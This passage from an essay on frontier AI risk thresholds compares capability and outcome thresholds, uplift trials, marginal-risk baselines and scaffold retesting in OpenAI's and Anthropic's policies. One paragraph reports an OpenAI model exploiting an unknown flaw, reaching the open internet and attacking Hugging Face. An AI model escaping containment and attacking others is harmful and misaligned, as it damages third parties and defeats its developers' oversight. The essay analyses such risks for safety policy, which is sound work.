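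Still, the null result is weak evidence of safety. With 76 people in each group and a success rate of 6.6% without AI, a trial has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true doubling of that rate. Even if nobody in a group of 77 had succeeded, the true success rate could have been nearly 4%. A safety rule may cover much rarer events, since one unusually capable and determined person among thousands could do great harm. Few such people volunteer for trials. The participants were also novices working alone, whereas Anthropic's newer threshold is about a funded team with relevant training.

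The trials are also slow. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time the companies had released stronger models. A null result for one model therefore can't rule out risk from its successors. It also can't rule out risk from the same model with a better scaffold, such as one that checks photographs of a novice's work and points out mistakes.

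### Measuring abilities or estimating harm

The main argument for capability thresholds is that developers can test a model before it harms anyone, without knowing how many people would misuse it or how well the police would respond. A test in a sealed environment can show that a model can do something no criminal has yet tried. The severe harms that OpenAI tries to prevent involve thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rule that applied only after such an event would be useless, so even a harm threshold has to rely on predictions.

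A model can also cross a capability threshold when it poses little danger. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated an early form of self-replication by AI as a reason for stricter protections. In 2024 the company made it a checkpoint that leads to more testing instead, because it no longer believed that this level of ability justified the protections. But people and models working together may cause harm without any model crossing a capability threshold.

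Outcome thresholds deal with both problems by asking how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In a simple model, the expected harm from misuse is

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage.

AI might increase the first factor by persuading more people that they could succeed, and the second by giving them better help. Any substitute that raises either factor counts, whether a scaffold or a friend with laboratory experience. There are few past attacks from which to estimate these factors. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, the expected harm could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. A company under commercial pressure could easily choose assumptions that put its model below the risk threshold.

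Outcomes can be hard to measure even after they have begun. For example, METR, an experienced outside evaluator with unusual access to Anthropic, couldn't say with confidence whether the company's research progress had doubled. Its interval for the speed-up included values on both sides of Anthropic's twofold threshold.

A cyberattack in July 2026 exposed a similar problem on the capability side. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code, got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wildeford argued that if this didn't reach the Critical level, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. Another expert told Fortune that the threshold might require a more serious kind of flaw, such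 as one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system.

The text allows both readings because it requires attacks on "many" secure systems and flaws "of all severity levels", and one incident can't establish either. Astra, the model OpenAI later rated Critical, was not involved. Another company had suffered real damage while the newest model OpenAI had assessed was still rated High. A sensible rule would treat such an incident as a trigger in itself, at least for temporary extra precautions while testers find out what the model can do.

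Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk it will accept, then works out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and bases its everyday decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities. This keeps the practical advantage of testing while giving outsiders a way to challenge the company's choice of capabilities. If it turned out that people could cause the same harm with a weaker model and some help, the company would have to lower the capability threshold.

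Few companies have taken the first step of defining the risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored the rules of all 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% for defining tolerable risk. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The scores involve judgement and describe the rules as they stood in 2025, but they suggest that most companies did not base their capability thresholds on a stated level of risk.

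### Scenarios in place of a list of abilities

A risk scenario connects an ability to a harm by describing who would act, what they already have, what stops them now, and how AI might remove that obstacle. Scenarios are the most natural way to include substitutes, because the analyst can ask whether the obstacle would disappear if the attacker used a long record of notes, many attempts with a reliable way to check them, or two models from different companies.

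Anthropic's rule about scarce specialists is close to a scenario, since it specifies the team's resources and the expertise the team lacks. A research rule could similarly test whether ten researchers with the company's best system can do what 50 could do without it, at a similar total cost, rather than whether a model can replace a junior researcher. The laboratory with 100 projects would meet that threshold long before its models could work alone. Such a rule would need regular trials like those METR ran with software developers, which have become difficult because developers don't want to work without AI.

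Scenarios only help with dangers that somebody has imagined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It adds that the methods for this are immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompting, tools and the other software they connect to. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A list of scenarios therefore works best alongside broad capability tests, which may reveal dangers the list misses.

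### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. Using this measure keeps a rule from counting information that anyone could find in a library as a risk from the model. The measure depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares the help its model gives expert teams with the help they could get from the best AI of 2023. Fixing the baseline keeps AI's total contribution in the measurement. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. It gets harder every year, because researchers running a trial now would have to give the comparison group the internet as it was in 2023.

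A company may instead compare its model with those that competitors already offer. If each new generation raises the chance of a catastrophe by 10% compared with the last, every release looks like a small step, but ten releases multiply the chance by 2.6. And if two companies offer equally dangerous models, each can justify keeping its own by truthfully saying that withdrawing it would barely reduce the risk, although withdrawing both would reduce it a lot.

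Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow this second kind of comparison, with conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires a public analysis of its competitors and approval from its board and an independent trust whenever such a comparison plays a major role in a decision.

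Anthropic also changed what it promises to do once a threshold is reached. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, its policy has separated the measures it plans to take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This is a real problem, but Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken everywhere. Reporting both marginal and total risk would make that easier to notice, because readers could see a small marginal risk next to a large and growing total.

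### Strong scaffolds and repeated testing

If a threshold covers what people can do with a model, testers have to use the model at least as well as those people would. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds and the highest settings. It treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better scaffold. In 2025, Anthropic committed to consider the scaffolds, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. Testing with one scaffold isn't enough, because the best scaffold for one model may be a poor choice for another, as the comparisons of coding agents showed.

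Companies don't always manage to test this thoroughly. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and taking the best of several answers. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But repeated attempts can greatly improve results where success is easy to recognise, so a model that looks harmless in a single attempt may be dangerous if allowed a hundred.

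Customers can sometimes buy those extra attempts. OpenAI's "Pro" versions use more computing power on each answer, partly by working on a problem several times in parallel. When GPT-5 came close to the High level for biology, OpenAI also tested its Pro version on biology. But the 2026 safety report on GPT-5.4 did not cover its Pro version. A threshold that formally counts repeated attempts offers little protection if the company tests a weaker product than the one it sells.

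Better tools can also make an unchanged model cross a threshold after its release. To address this, Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new check when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements in scaffolds and other techniques had accumulated. Anthropic based the second condition on time because it had no good way to measure those improvements. A new scaffold that helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would exceed the fourfold threshold, but if it appeared a week after a test, it could go unexamined for almost six months.

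The 2026 policy replaces this schedule with a report every three to six months on all the models Anthropic offers to the public, which gives the company a regular occasion to reconsider old models. Retesting whenever a widely available scaffold produces a large gain on any difficult task would be safer than waiting for the next report. A small set of automatically run and scored tests would make this affordable, and the company could run human trials only on models whose results had changed.

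Retesting a model is useful only if the company can still act on the result. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards and combine it with later scaffolds. A company that plans to publish weights therefore has to estimate beforehand what people will be able to do with the model years later, and leave a much wider margin below the threshold.
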